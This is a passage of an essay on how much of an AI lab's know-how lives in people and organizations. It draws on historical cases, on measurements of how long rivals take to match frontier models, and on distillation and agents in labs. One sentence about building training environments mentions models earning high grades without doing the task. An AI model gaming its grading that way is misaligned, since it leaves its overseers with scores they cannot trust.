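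There is evidence on the other side. Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* describes the Nth Country Experiment, in which the Livermore laboratory recruited three physicists with recent doctorates because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons. They had to produce a credible weapon design from unclassified information and, as the article's title indicates, they produced a design. They did not have to manufacture the parts or make the weapon work. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves accept that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly.

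Much of the tacit knowledge needed to match the best version of a technology may be unnecessary for building one that merely works. This matters for AI because a small group can train a modest language model from public instructions, but a frontier lab has to improve on models its competitors have already released.

Designers can also lose the means of acquiring judgement. Gusterson (2005) describes American weapons scientists trying to train successors who would maintain weapons they could not test. They had test data from the 1950s and 1960s, some of it long buried in filing cabinets, but had to work out how to interpret it and could not run experiments to check their interpretations. Even replacing the epoxy in an old weapon could frighten a design team.

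AI researchers are in a much better position with small experiments, which they can repeat as often as their computing allows. If no one at a lab remembered why it uses a particular deduplication threshold, researchers could test other thresholds on small models. The main training run is more like the untestable weapon, so lost know-how should be much easier to recover for small models than for the largest ones.

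### Routines as an organization's memory

In *Skills*, a chapter of their 1982 book *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter propose that an individual's skills are analogous to an organization's routines, its regular ways of doing things. Just as a practised driver changes gear without thinking through each movement, a firm can process an order without anyone working out each time who should do what.

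According to AcaWiki's summary of *An evolutionary theory of economic change*, Nelson and Winter argue that firms "remember by doing", meaning they preserve a routine by performing it. The knowledge ultimately belongs to individuals, but no individual needs to have all of it. In a lab, one engineer may know how to prepare a dataset, another may know which changes to its format will break the training code, and each may rely on the other to ask before changing anything. If both leave, the lab may keep the dataset and the code but lose the habit that kept them compatible.

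Levitt and March (1988) add that routines pass on the lessons of experience without the experience, as the three-minute rule does for navigators. Organizations spread routines through training, imitation, hiring, and buying other companies. Levitt and March warn that the resulting memory is sometimes jumbled or lost. An organization may therefore remember the wrong thing and keep following a rule after the problem it solved has disappeared.

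More than twenty years after the book, some scholars still complained that researchers defined and measured routines inconsistently, and that the theory did not explain how routines arise from what individuals do. That is a serious problem for applying the theory to an AI lab. If two labs have similar staff and computing but one produces better models, people can easily credit routines for the difference, but it's hard to show that routines caused it.

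According to Taber's (2013) review of Collins's 2010 book, *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins also came to hold that a significant form of tacit knowledge is located in society, and that individuals are like parasites feeding on it. In a Physics Today interview, *Q&A* (2021), he compared science to learning a language or a culture, which suggests that newcomers need to spend time among people who already practise the science.

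Language models have learned to use many languages from enormous amounts of text, without growing up among the speakers. This weakens the case that a machine cannot learn what people learn by immersion. A particular lab's ways of working may still be harder for a model to learn, because there are billions of written examples of a language, while a team's habit of checking with one another before a large run may have left almost no written trace.

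### Surgeons who work at several hospitals

If know-how belongs to individuals, people should be about as good at their work after changing employer as before. If much of it belongs to the organization, they should do worse in a new place, at least until they learn how it works. Comparing people before and after a move is an imperfect test, however, because they also gain experience and may have moved because things were going badly.

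Huckman and Pisano (2006), in *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, avoided some of these problems by studying heart surgeons who operated at several hospitals within the same year. A surgeon leads a team that usually includes an anaesthesiologist, nurses and technicians, each of whom works for a single hospital. The surgeon therefore works with mostly different people and equipment at each hospital. This allowed the researchers to separate a surgeon's general ability from the quality of the hospital, and both from how well the surgeon did at that particular hospital. According to the Financial Express' *Swapping scalpel for healthcare consulting*, the surgeons practised in Pennsylvania and the study compared death rates.

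Huckman and Pisano's main finding, as quoted by Healthcare Economist (2009), is that surgeons' performance at a hospital improved significantly when they had recently done more procedures there. Doing more procedures at other hospitals brought no significant improvement. Huckman and Pisano also give what they call preliminary evidence that this happens because surgeons become familiar with the assets of a particular organization. That could include knowing the equipment and knowing what a certain nurse will do without being asked.

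The study covers only the benefit of recent practice, which is one part of what makes a good surgeon. These surgeons brought years of training to every hospital, and no hospital could have done the operations without them. The pattern could also arise because doctors send more patients to a surgeon at the hospital where his results are already good, in which case good results lead to high volume there rather than the other way round.

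In these cases, know-how moved with people to different degrees. Staff visits and transfers spread laser-building between laboratories quite well. British scientists brought back experience of working on the bomb, but not enough to copy it quickly. The surgeons could work anywhere, yet some of what they gained from practice at one hospital seems not to have carried over to others. A likely reason is that the jobs differ in how much one person can do. A physicist who has built a TEA laser has done most of the work himself, whereas a surgeon always depends on a team, and a bomb designer depends on specialists whose work he may hardly understand.

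An AI researcher who designs and analyses small experiments can take much of that skill to another employer. But getting an idea into a frontier model also depends on engineers, shared code and evaluations that stay behind.

### Labs founded by people from other labs

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic describes 2021 to 2023 as the period when it built the first Claude, and says that work there at first looked like work at any other tech company, with people writing code and documents on laptops. It is now a frontier lab. Mistral and xAI, both started in 2023, also had founders from established AI groups. Mistral's had worked at Google DeepMind and Meta, and xAI's founding team included people from DeepMind and OpenAI. Both released a first model before the end of that year, although a first model need not be close to the frontier.

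People who leave a lab are not entitled to take its code or experiment records. Anthropic's founders still succeeded in building a new organization, which suggests that experienced people carry a good deal of what a lab needs. But they left as a group, and many of them had worked together, so they may have brought some of their old routines as well as their individual skills. A lab that hired the same number of people who had never worked together might have found it harder.

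They also had money to buy computing, and they did not have to rediscover everything, because OpenAI had published the design of GPT-3. To find out how much the founders' experience mattered, one would compare them with a group that had the same money, chips and published papers, but nobody from a leading lab. A list of well-known labs does not provide that comparison, partly because it tends to leave out companies that spent their money and never produced a good model.

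OpenAI continued to produce frontier models after Anthropic's founders left, so their departure added a second frontier lab without ending the first. Unlike a machine, know-how can leave with some people and still remain with those who stay. OpenAI must have kept enough people, records and working habits to carry on. It could also hire replacements, so its survival does not show that the departures did it little harm.

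Meta is a different case because it already had ample money and computing, and the engineers and software behind Llama 3, when it recruited researchers from rival labs in 2025 at very high pay. Its managers, who were well informed, evidently thought these people would bring something the company lacked, though companies sometimes overpay for stars.

### When agents answer the questions

People in a lab pass on much of its unwritten know-how when a colleague gets stuck and asks for help. Researchers at OpenAI now seem to ask colleagues for help less often. Attendance at office hours has fallen, and OpenAI reported in September 2026 that researchers were also posting less in one of the main internal channels where they ask other teams for technical support. The company knew of no other human-run support channel that these requests had moved to. One team had stopped holding office hours so it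 could spend the time improving its systems.

Agents probably now answer many of these questions, since OpenAI's staff say that agents are very good at troubleshooting the internal research infrastructure. But a researcher who posts a question has already put the problem into words, and a colleague would often have answered in words too, so this does not mean that the agents have acquired skills that are hard to describe. The answer may already have been in the code or an old discussion, where an agent can search for longer than a person would. The fall in posts is therefore mainly evidence about knowledge that nobody had organized well enough to find. Some of the fall could also come from systems breaking less often, and a count of posts cannot show whether the remaining questions are the hardest.

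In November 2026, OpenAI published an update with agents' success rates for different kinds of work. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article about the update, agents succeeded in 72% of cases when answering technical questions but only 29% when building environments for training and evaluating models. One possible reason for the gap is that building a good environment requires anticipating how a model might get a high grade without doing the task, which is hard to look up. The rates also depend on what employees choose to delegate, as OpenAI warns, so they are not a ranking of tasks by how much tacit knowledge they need.

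Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports an internal poll in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with OpenAI's latest internal model to having both a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. They might have found an engineer with years of experience on OpenAI's own systems more attractive, and that comparison would better test whether the model has the lab's local know-how.

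An incident at Anthropic more closely resembles the troubles of the laser builders. A routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little more than text about the problem. Claude tested one environment setting at a time until it found an obscure debugging flag that was causing the crashes, then reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while Anthropic says such work would normally take two or three days.

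Like the transformer's inductance, the flag was a detail that seemed unimportant until somebody discovered that it mattered. Claude could rediscover this without help from an experienced colleague because each attempt was quick and a crash is easy to recognize. If a setting's effect appears only after three weeks of a large run, or only as a slightly worse model, trying the settings one by one may cost more than any lab would pay. Agents can therefore make up for much missing know-how when experiments are cheap, but otherwise they will still need somebody's experience or some substitute for it.

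Help from a colleague also does more than solve the immediate problem. An employee quoted by Anthropic says work there ran on "a gift economy of small favors". Asking someone to help get a script running created a little debt and some awareness of what the other person was doing. The employee says Claude is faster and creates no debt, but each request to it is a lost chance to work with somebody.

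The laser laboratories traded information in a similar way. Nearly all of them told Collins that they preferred to give it to people who had something to give back. Eleven of the twelve links he mapped involved more than the laser itself, such as earlier exchanges about other equipment or an acquaintance between the scientists. One link in North America existed because a member of one laboratory had been best man at the wedding of someone at the other. If favours of this kind keep people in touch, a lab that replaces such favours with help from agents may solve its immediate problems faster but leave its teams knowing less about one another's work.

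Whether that does harm depends on how much the lab still relies on its people to notice problems. Navy navigation teams caught errors partly because the senior members had done the junior jobs themselves. Another Anthropic employee describes days when everything breaks and they don't understand why, and have no idea what they've been doing lately. The company selected these remarks, and two employees can't show how common the experience is. But the remarks suggest that a lab's agents could get better at its work while its staff understand less of it.

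The agents read and write text, so a lab can save a record of what they did, whereas a conversation at a colleague's desk usually leaves none. Over time a lab could build a much fuller account of how its problems were solved than it has ever had, and later agents could search it. But even a full record may not show which steps mattered, as with the OPT-175B logbook. To find out, a person or another agent would have to repeat the work with one thing changed.

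## How long outsiders take to match a frontier result

Outsiders can't read a lab's experiment records, but they can see what its models do. Once a lab releases a model with a new ability, its rivals know the ability is possible and often have some idea how the lab achieved it. If a rival with similar computing power still needs a year to catch up, it must have lacked something besides the published idea. That could be the kind of know-how the laser builders were missing, or something more ordinary, such as a data mix the first lab kept secret.

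Replication lag is the time between a lab's frontier result and the first comparable result by an outside group. Unlike interviews, it doesn't depend on how important a lab's employees think they are. But "comparable" can mean several things, and a lag can have several causes.

### What counts as a match

The simplest test is whether an outsider's model scores as well on the same benchmark, however the outsider built it. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) takes a model released on date D, finds the earliest date T on which any proprietary model had scored at least as high, and defines the gap as D − T. By this measure GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was 3.4 months behind, because it matched GPT-5.4. The best model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60 to GLM-5.2's 51, and nobody can know how many months behind the leader a group is until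 somebody catches up.

A group can also reproduce a method by getting the same technique to work, perhaps only in a small model. Or it can try to reproduce a whole model from the paper that describes it. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a Rethink Priorities study by Ben Cottier, counts a model as reproduced only if a group trains one from scratch with an identical architecture and comes within 2% of the original on the same benchmarks. A group may pass one of these tests and fail another. For instance, it may get the method to work but lack the chips to use it at full size.

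### GPT-3

OpenAI published GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. By December 2020, seven months later, DeepMind had trained a better model, Gopher. The first successful replication of GPT-3 itself was Meta's OPT-175B, which appeared in May 2022, after 23 months. Cottier knew of only one other explicit attempt, by the research collective EleutherAI, and it had not succeeded.

Outsiders would have measured the lag to Gopher as 19 months rather than seven, because DeepMind did not publish Gopher until December 2021. Cottier estimates that DeepMind could have had the paper ready nine months sooner, and thinks the company waited partly to delay wide access to a powerful model.

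DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing power to build something like GPT-3. In Cottier's account, they had not appreciated how useful such models were, or how predictably they improved with size. So they mainly lacked a judgement about which research deserved computing time. Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's capabilities as the factor that most sped up its imitators. He guesses that if OpenAI had published nothing, anyone else would have taken another six months to discover what GPT-3 could do or the scaling laws behind it, with a range of one to 18 months.

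The cost of computing was the main obstacle for other groups, followed by the difficulty of finding people with the right expertise. Data and algorithmic ideas were minor obstacles, since most of the ideas became public. Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI spent about $12 million on computing for GPT-3's final training run, and $49 million including earlier experiments and failed attempts. It estimates that Meta spent $1.7 million and $6 million respectively on OPT-175B, with a core team of 11 people compared with OpenAI's 25. Newer chips, up to six times as efficient, account for part of the saving. Meta could also use open-source software and published advice that did not exist when OpenAI started.

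The same study estimates that replicating GPT-3 on a computing budget of about $2 million would have required talent and hardware that only three to seven labs in the world had. With about $10 million, a group could have afforded more failures and a less efficient training run, so it would have needed only about four people who together had two years' experience training models with at least a billion parameters. These estimates are rough, and the larger budget could be anywhere from $3 million to $30 million. Still, they suggest that a group copying a known design could have replaced much of the best labs' know-how with several million dollars of extra computing.

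The work was also easier than the 23-month gap suggests. The gap is measured from OpenAI's publication, whether or not anyone was trying to replicate the model, and Meta's main training run took about two months. It can also be hard to tell whether a replication has succeeded. Zhang and colleagues found that running GPT-3 itself did not always give the scores OpenAI had reported.

### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

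On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI said it trained the model with large-scale reinforcement learning, and that results improved with more of this training and with more time spent reasoning. It did not disclose the algorithm, the training tasks or what it rewarded, and users saw only a summary of the model's reasoning.

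The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025, with weights (the model's parameters) that anyone could download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) puts R1's lag at 130 days, exactly the time since o1-preview's release. DeepSeek had already let people try a preview in its chat service 69 days after o1-preview came out.

DeepSeek's paper on R1 supplied many of the details that OpenAI had withheld. It describes an experimental model, R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made by applying reinforcement learning directly to its base model, with no worked examples of reasoning. Training rewarded the right format and a correct final answer, which software could check, but did not grade the steps in between. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

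R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched languages. So for R1, DeepSeek started by training on a few thousand readable examples, then applied reinforcement learning and had the resulting model produce about 600,000 more examples. It trained R1 on these and about 200,000 examples of other kinds, then ran another round of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek published this recipe and the weights, but not the training data or the full training code.

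DeepSeek had to find out for itself that such a simple reward would work. Many people outside OpenAI guessed that o1 depended on grading every step of the reasoning, or on searching through many possible steps. DeepSeek tried both and reported that it could not make either work well at scale. Outsiders can't tell from a finished model which plausible ideas its makers abandoned, so they may have to repeat the same failures.

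But DeepSeek already had a strong base model, a computing cluster and engineers used to working on both, and it had published its reinforcement learning algorithm seven months before o1-preview appeared. The 130 days therefore measure how long a working organization took to add one missing piece, and don't include the longer time spent building the organization.

R1 also matched o1-preview more closely on tests than in use, at least according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), which claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, but a model can match a rival in competition mathematics and still be well behind it in the work that customers pay for.

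### How far behind open models are in 2026

Most recent estimates compare closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI did this for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, using an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the latest date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. The lag from that date to the day in question averaged four months. Epoch AI's previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

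This method is lenient toward open models. Epoch repeatedly resampled its benchmark data, recalculated the scores, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch required the open model's actual score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Kimi K2.6's score is lower, but the margins of error are several points wide, so a lenient test can count the two as level.

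The lag also varies with the task. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind. On a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse. AISI regards the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so open models had been catching up on cyber tasks.

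Later results on cyber are less favourable to open models. In the Epoch analysis *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks.

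On broader measures, the lag has stayed at a few months. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, an advocate of open models, estimated the lag at 4.4 months in September, based on the length of task that a model can complete. On 3 December 2026, Raschka found that the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind on an index designed for comparing models over time, and the best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro had been only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, but the lag had grown by a day every day since then because no better open model had followed.

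About six months earlier, Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) extended a trend line on a single index and projected that the gap would vanish on that date. The title was partly a joke. When the company repeated the analysis on 18 benchmarks, the gap stayed flat at just under five months.

Public benchmarks probably make these lags look too short, since a developer can tune its model to tests it has seen. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may come from poor hosting by the companies that run open models for testers, which lowers the models' scores. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Artificial Analysis has since rebuilt its widely used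 index so that labs cannot train on most of the test. On the current version, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*.

Release dates can make the lag look shorter or longer than it is. Closed labs may have had a model for months before the public saw it, as DeepMind had Gopher, which makes outsiders look closer than they are. Open developers also wait to release their models. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese report on work by the analyst firm RedMonk, says the delay between announcing a model and releasing its weights has generally grown. Dating an open model by the release of its weights adds this delay to the lag, although the developer already had the model.

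### What can lengthen or shorten a lag

Suppose a lab announces a result and a rival matches it four months later. If the rival had to train a new base model, the main training run alone could have taken two of those months, even if its researchers had known what to do from the start. Matching an improvement in post-training can be quicker, because the rival can apply it to a base model it already has.

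A rival with too few chips will take longer, however good its researchers are, because it can run fewer experiments and may have to settle for a smaller final model. A long lag caused by a chip shortage is therefore not evidence about the rival's know-how. Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) reportedly postponed releases in late 2026 because it had lost access to advanced chips.

Outsiders also don't always need as much computing as the leader. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and OpenAI trained GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10²⁵, about eleven times as many. Moonshot's model came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored only 1.8 points lower. Epoch calls the GPT-5 figure speculative, and both figures leave out the experiments before the final run. The leader usually has to run more of those experiments, since it can't know in advance which ideas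 will work.

Secrecy can lengthen a lag even when the missing knowledge would fit in a sentence. If an employee who knows the secret joins a rival, the rival's lag may shrink immediately, but people who have only the published papers gain nothing. Meta recruited heavily from other labs in 2025, and in April 2026 it released Muse Spark, which scored 155.1 on Epoch's index, almost matching the 155.3 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had scored two months earlier. The recruits probably helped, but Meta was also spending heavily on computing, and the scores do not show how much each contributed.

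A rival can also train its model on the leader's outputs, which is called distillation. The rival sends the leader's model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. If the leader's model displays its reasoning, the rival can copy that too, which is one reason a lab might hide it.

In its paper on R1, DeepSeek tested how well this works. It trained one version of Alibaba's smaller model Qwen-32B with large-scale reinforcement learning, and another only on examples it had prepared while building R1. On the 2024 AIME, the first version scored 47.0% and the second scored 72.6%. Imitating the stronger model was far more effective than repeating the process that had made it strong, and the imitator did not need a working reinforcement learning system.

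A short lag can mean that competence is easy to rebuild or that the follower copied another lab's results. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek training on its models' outputs, a practice called distillation. Tom's Hardware notes that several leading Chinese labs deny that distillation explains their progress. Copying does not easily explain DeepSeek's preference for a simple reward, since OpenAI had not revealed the reward it used, but training on OpenAI's outputs could still have improved DeepSeek's base model.

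The weaker results of open models on private tests and long cyberattacks would be expected if their makers relied on distillation. A copied model should do best on questions like those the copier asked, and worst where the leader's model refuses to answer, as many do when asked to attack a computer system. But tuning models to public benchmarks would produce much the same pattern. AISI says it cannot tell whether a model that stalls during a long attack lacks skill at hacking or at long tasks in general.

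If Chinese models fall further behind the frontier after October 2026, the lag alone won't show how important copying had been, because two things changed at around the same time. Anthropic announced stronger defences against distillation that month, and the US government was making it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in other Asian countries. Tom's Hardware suggests that the gap could grow to nine months and names both changes as causes, but doesn't say where the figure comes from.

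Organizational capability is whatever part of the delay these other factors don't explain, so its effect is easy to overestimate. For instance, an analyst who doesn't know that a rival lacked chips will attribute the delay to poor organization.

### A comparison that would separate the causes

An experiment to separate the causes would compare groups that have similar computing power and start work on the same result at the same time. Some would be established labs, and others would be new teams of equally experienced people who had never worked together. Half of each kind could train on the leader's outputs, and the rest would have no access to them. Each group would be timed from when it began work until its result passed private tests.

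Suppose that, without access to the outputs, the established labs took four months and the new teams took fourteen. The extra ten months would be a fair estimate of how long it takes to build the organization, including the shared code. If new teams with access finished in five months, then distillation could replace most of that work, at least for matching a result that already exists. Researchers would then cut off those teams' access and measure how quickly they could improve the model further, since a team that had only copied would have little to build on.

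Nobody is going to run this experiment with frontier labs, but some real cases resemble parts of it. xAI, founded in 2023 with experienced recruits from other labs, released Grok 4 in July 2025. It scored 147.4 on Epoch's index, level with the 147.3 of OpenAI's o3, released twelve weeks earlier. A new company had built a competitive organization in about two years. It may have needed far more compute to move that fast. Epoch speculatively estimates that training Grok 4 took nearly eight times as much compute as GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored higher. That would fit Cottier's view that a group can make up for some missing know-how by spending more, but the compute figures are uncertain, and it isn't public how much xAI learned from other companies' outputs.

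The established labs stay very close to one another in performance. Between 5 February and 5 March 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, whose scores are all within 1.4 points of one another. None of the three labs seems to have know-how that the others cannot soon match or do without. But all three have large organizations and enormous computing budgets, so their similar scores are not evidence that a group could manage without such an organization.

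### Agents that reproduce papers

Researchers can also use AI agents to find out how much the published description of an idea leaves out. An agent can try to reproduce a paper without having worked in the laboratory that wrote it, and the test can be repeated with many papers.

CORE-Bench, which AI systems have already saturated, is the easier test because the agent receives the original code and data. It has to install the right software, run the code and read off the results. PaperBench, which OpenAI published in April 2025, requires the agent to write the code itself. It uses 20 machine learning papers from a 2024 conference. The papers' authors helped break each reproduction into small parts that a grader can mark separately, with 8,316 parts across the 20 papers.

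The best agent in the original PaperBench study scored 21.0%, but the agents used models that are now well over a year old, so their scores are no longer a guide to what agents can do. On a subset of three papers, people with or working towards doctorates in machine learning scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work. That result is still informative because it shows that trained researchers with the paper in front of them completed less than half of the graded work in that time, although they would presumably have done better with more.

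Reproducing a paper is nevertheless much easier than reproducing a lab. The authors have already chosen a question worth asking and found an approach that works, whereas DeepSeek had to discover which approaches to abandon. The agent also knows what result it should get, so it can tell a bug from a bad idea more easily than someone doing original research, where no paper gives the answer.

Benchmark experiments are also smaller than a lab's training runs. They have to be cheap enough to repeat, so the agent never has to keep thousands of chips running for two months or decide what to do when the loss jumps on the twentieth day. And it only has to get one paper's idea to work in isolation, whereas a lab has to combine dozens of changes in a single training run.

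## Bell Labs, the Manhattan Project and Xerox PARC as research organizations

Historians have studied Bell Labs, the Manhattan Project and Xerox PARC for decades. In a few episodes from their history, the organization of the work changed while most of the same people stayed on. These episodes offer some evidence of how organization affects research, which is useful because nobody will run a controlled experiment on how to organize a frontier lab.

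### Bell Labs

AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, set up Bell Telephone Laboratories in 1925 with its manufacturing company, Western Electric. Telephone customers paid for the research through their bills. Because AT&T was a regulated monopoly, the money kept coming whether or not a particular project worked.

The network also gave the researchers many problems to solve. Mervin Kelly, a physicist who later ran the laboratory, began with the short life of the vacuum tubes that amplified telephone calls. In a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, John Pierce writes that Kelly's group extended it from 1,000 hours to 80,000. A company that only sold tubes might have lost business by making them last so long, but AT&T owned the network and saved money on replacements.

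In a 1950 lecture to the Royal Society in London, Kelly explained how Bell Labs worked. In the blogger Antoine Buteau's summary, it linked basic research, systems engineering and development for manufacture. Researchers studied subjects such as the behaviour of solids. Systems engineers compared the results with what the telephone network needed and judged which were worth turning into equipment. Development engineers then designed something a factory could make, and some of them worked in branch laboratories inside Western Electric's plants. An AI lab has to make a judgement like the systems engineers' when it decides which small-scale results should go into its main training run.

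The transistor came out of a group that mixed disciplines. John Bardeen, a theorist, had proposed that attempts to build a semiconductor amplifier were failing because electrons were trapped at the semiconductor's surface. Walter Brattain, an experimenter, tested the idea, and Robert Gibney, a chemist, suggested using a conducting liquid to get around the problem. About a month later, in December 1947, Bardeen and Brattain had a working transistor.

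Missouri S&T's *Inventing the future at 'the idea factory'* (2025) quotes the journalist Jon Gertner as saying that Kelly hired the best people he could find and then left them alone. In the National Academy of Sciences memoir, Pierce also credits Kelly with winning the support of AT&T's management, without which he could not have left his researchers alone for long. Even so, some good ideas met resistance. Gordon Teal, another chemist, believed that transistors needed large single crystals of germanium. William Shockley, who led the transistor group, at first saw little need for them, so Teal had to pursue the idea largely on his own initiative, though single crystals soon became essential.

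Buteau reports that A. Michael Noll, who worked at Bell Labs, disputes a popular explanation that it succeeded because its managers designed the long corridors at Murray Hill, its main site, to make people from different departments meet. Noll does remember open doors and conversations in the halls. People can easily mistake a feature of a successful laboratory for a cause of its success.

Bell Labs made an unusual effort to pass on what it had learned about transistors. In April 1952, engineers from 40 companies that had bought licences came to a nine-day course on making transistors, which included a visit to Western Electric's transistor factory. A patent describes an invention, but the licensees also needed the kind of know-how that the laser builders could get only from a laboratory with a working laser.

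Patents still affected how much others built on Bell's work. In 1956, to settle an antitrust case, AT&T agreed to license all its existing patents royalty-free. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2017), Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues compared Bell's patents with closely matched patents from other owners and estimated that the settlement increased later innovation building on Bell's patents by 17%. Young and small companies accounted for most of the increase. In the version published in 2020, they found that the increase lasted, but only outside telecommunications. This is probably because AT&T still dominated the market for telephone equipment, so a free license was of little use to a company that wanted to sell there.

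The same discoveries therefore led to more innovation once outsiders could use them freely, although nobody at Bell Labs had become better at research. The study measures only the effect of access to patents, and many of the firms that benefited must already have had capable engineers.

### Scientists and factories in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, began with research scattered among several universities. Los Alamos Science (1983) quotes the project's historian David Hawkins, who wrote that the lack of a single organization in one place had seriously hampered even the early calculations. The laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, opened in 1943 to bring the work together. Its leaders expected to need about 300 people, but by the end of the war about 7,000 were living and working there.

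Los Alamos was still only a small part of the project. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, Wellerstein (2013) used a once-secret personnel report to show that employment peaked at 125,310 in June 1944. Because so many workers left and had to be replaced, he estimates that about half a million people worked on the bombs before the war ended. Most of them built or ran the plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington, which produced enriched uranium and plutonium.

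About 6.6% of the staff operating the Oak Ridge plants left in an average month. If everyone had been equally likely to leave, more than half would have gone within a year. The plants kept running, so much of the know-how must have been in the equipment, the procedures, and a smaller number of engineers and supervisors who stayed.

Doubling the number of physicists at Los Alamos would not have made the plutonium arrive sooner, but better physics could reduce the amount each bomb needed. In late 1943, the mathematician John von Neumann argued that a bomb that squeezed its core with explosives might need less fissile material than one that fired two pieces together. AI researchers do something similar when they find a way to train a better model on the chips they already have.

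The Army limited what people at each site knew about the others to protect the project's secrets, which nearly caused a disaster at Oak Ridge. The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Los Alamos From Below*, recalls that his colleague Emilio Segrè visited the plant and saw workers wheeling around a tank of uranium solution. They intended to handle the purified uranium in the same way. The Army knew how much uranium a bomb needed and had concluded that the plant would never hold enough to be dangerous, but water slows neutrons, which greatly reduces the amount that can start a deadly reaction. The physicists at Los Alamos knew about this effect, but the people who knew where the tanks were worked at Oak Ridge.

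Feynman went to Oak Ridge to explain how to make the plant safe. An officer wanted him to give the engineers rules without the physics behind them, but Feynman insisted that nobody could follow the rules without understanding them, and a colonel agreed after about five minutes. Oak Ridge then set up its own groups to do the calculations. With only a list of rules, the engineers would have had to ask Los Alamos whenever they changed the design.

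Scientists could talk more freely inside Los Alamos, though this was not settled at first. In *Who was J. Robert Oppenheimer?*, Thorpe and Shapin (2000) used participants' recollections to argue that authority, communication and the division of labour at the laboratory were unclear and disputed. They argued that its director, Robert Oppenheimer, came to represent an open, collegial way of working, and that his personal authority helped make it acceptable. Shapin told the Harvard Gazette (2023) that many people had thought Oppenheimer had no organizational ability. He also called the project's resources enormous, which makes it hard to know how much any one person's leadership contributed.

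### The turn to implosion

Los Alamos originally planned for both its uranium and plutonium bombs to use a gun that fired one piece of material into another. By the summer of 1944, Segrè's group had found that this would not work for plutonium, because some of its atoms split spontaneously and would set off the chain reaction too early. The project expected to have enough uranium for only one bomb by the summer of 1945, but enough plutonium for several. The only practical way to use the plutonium was implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of it from all sides.

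Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory around this problem. OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific information, dates the change to July 1944, while *Weapon Physics Division*, a chapter of the project's own history, dates one of the main new divisions to August. That division, led by Robert Bacher, experimented with implosion and designed the bomb, and another, led by George Kistiakowsky, worked on the explosives. According to OSTI, Oppenheimer later appointed a committee to keep the implosion work on schedule. The laboratory successfully tested the bomb on 16 July 1945.

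Los Alamos could turn to implosion this quickly because a few people were already working on it. Seth Neddermeyer had been running small implosion experiments since 1943, when most of his colleagues preferred the gun design. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists, began reorganizing his staff around implosion in the spring of 1944. In July he replaced Edward Teller, who was more interested in the hydrogen bomb, as head of the implosion theory group. Kelly could let a good researcher at Bell Labs follow a hunch for years, while Oppenheimer had to put most of his staff on one problem. But if the laboratory had cancelled Neddermeyer's experiments as a distraction, Oppenheimer might have had no implosion work to move them to.

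### The punched-card group

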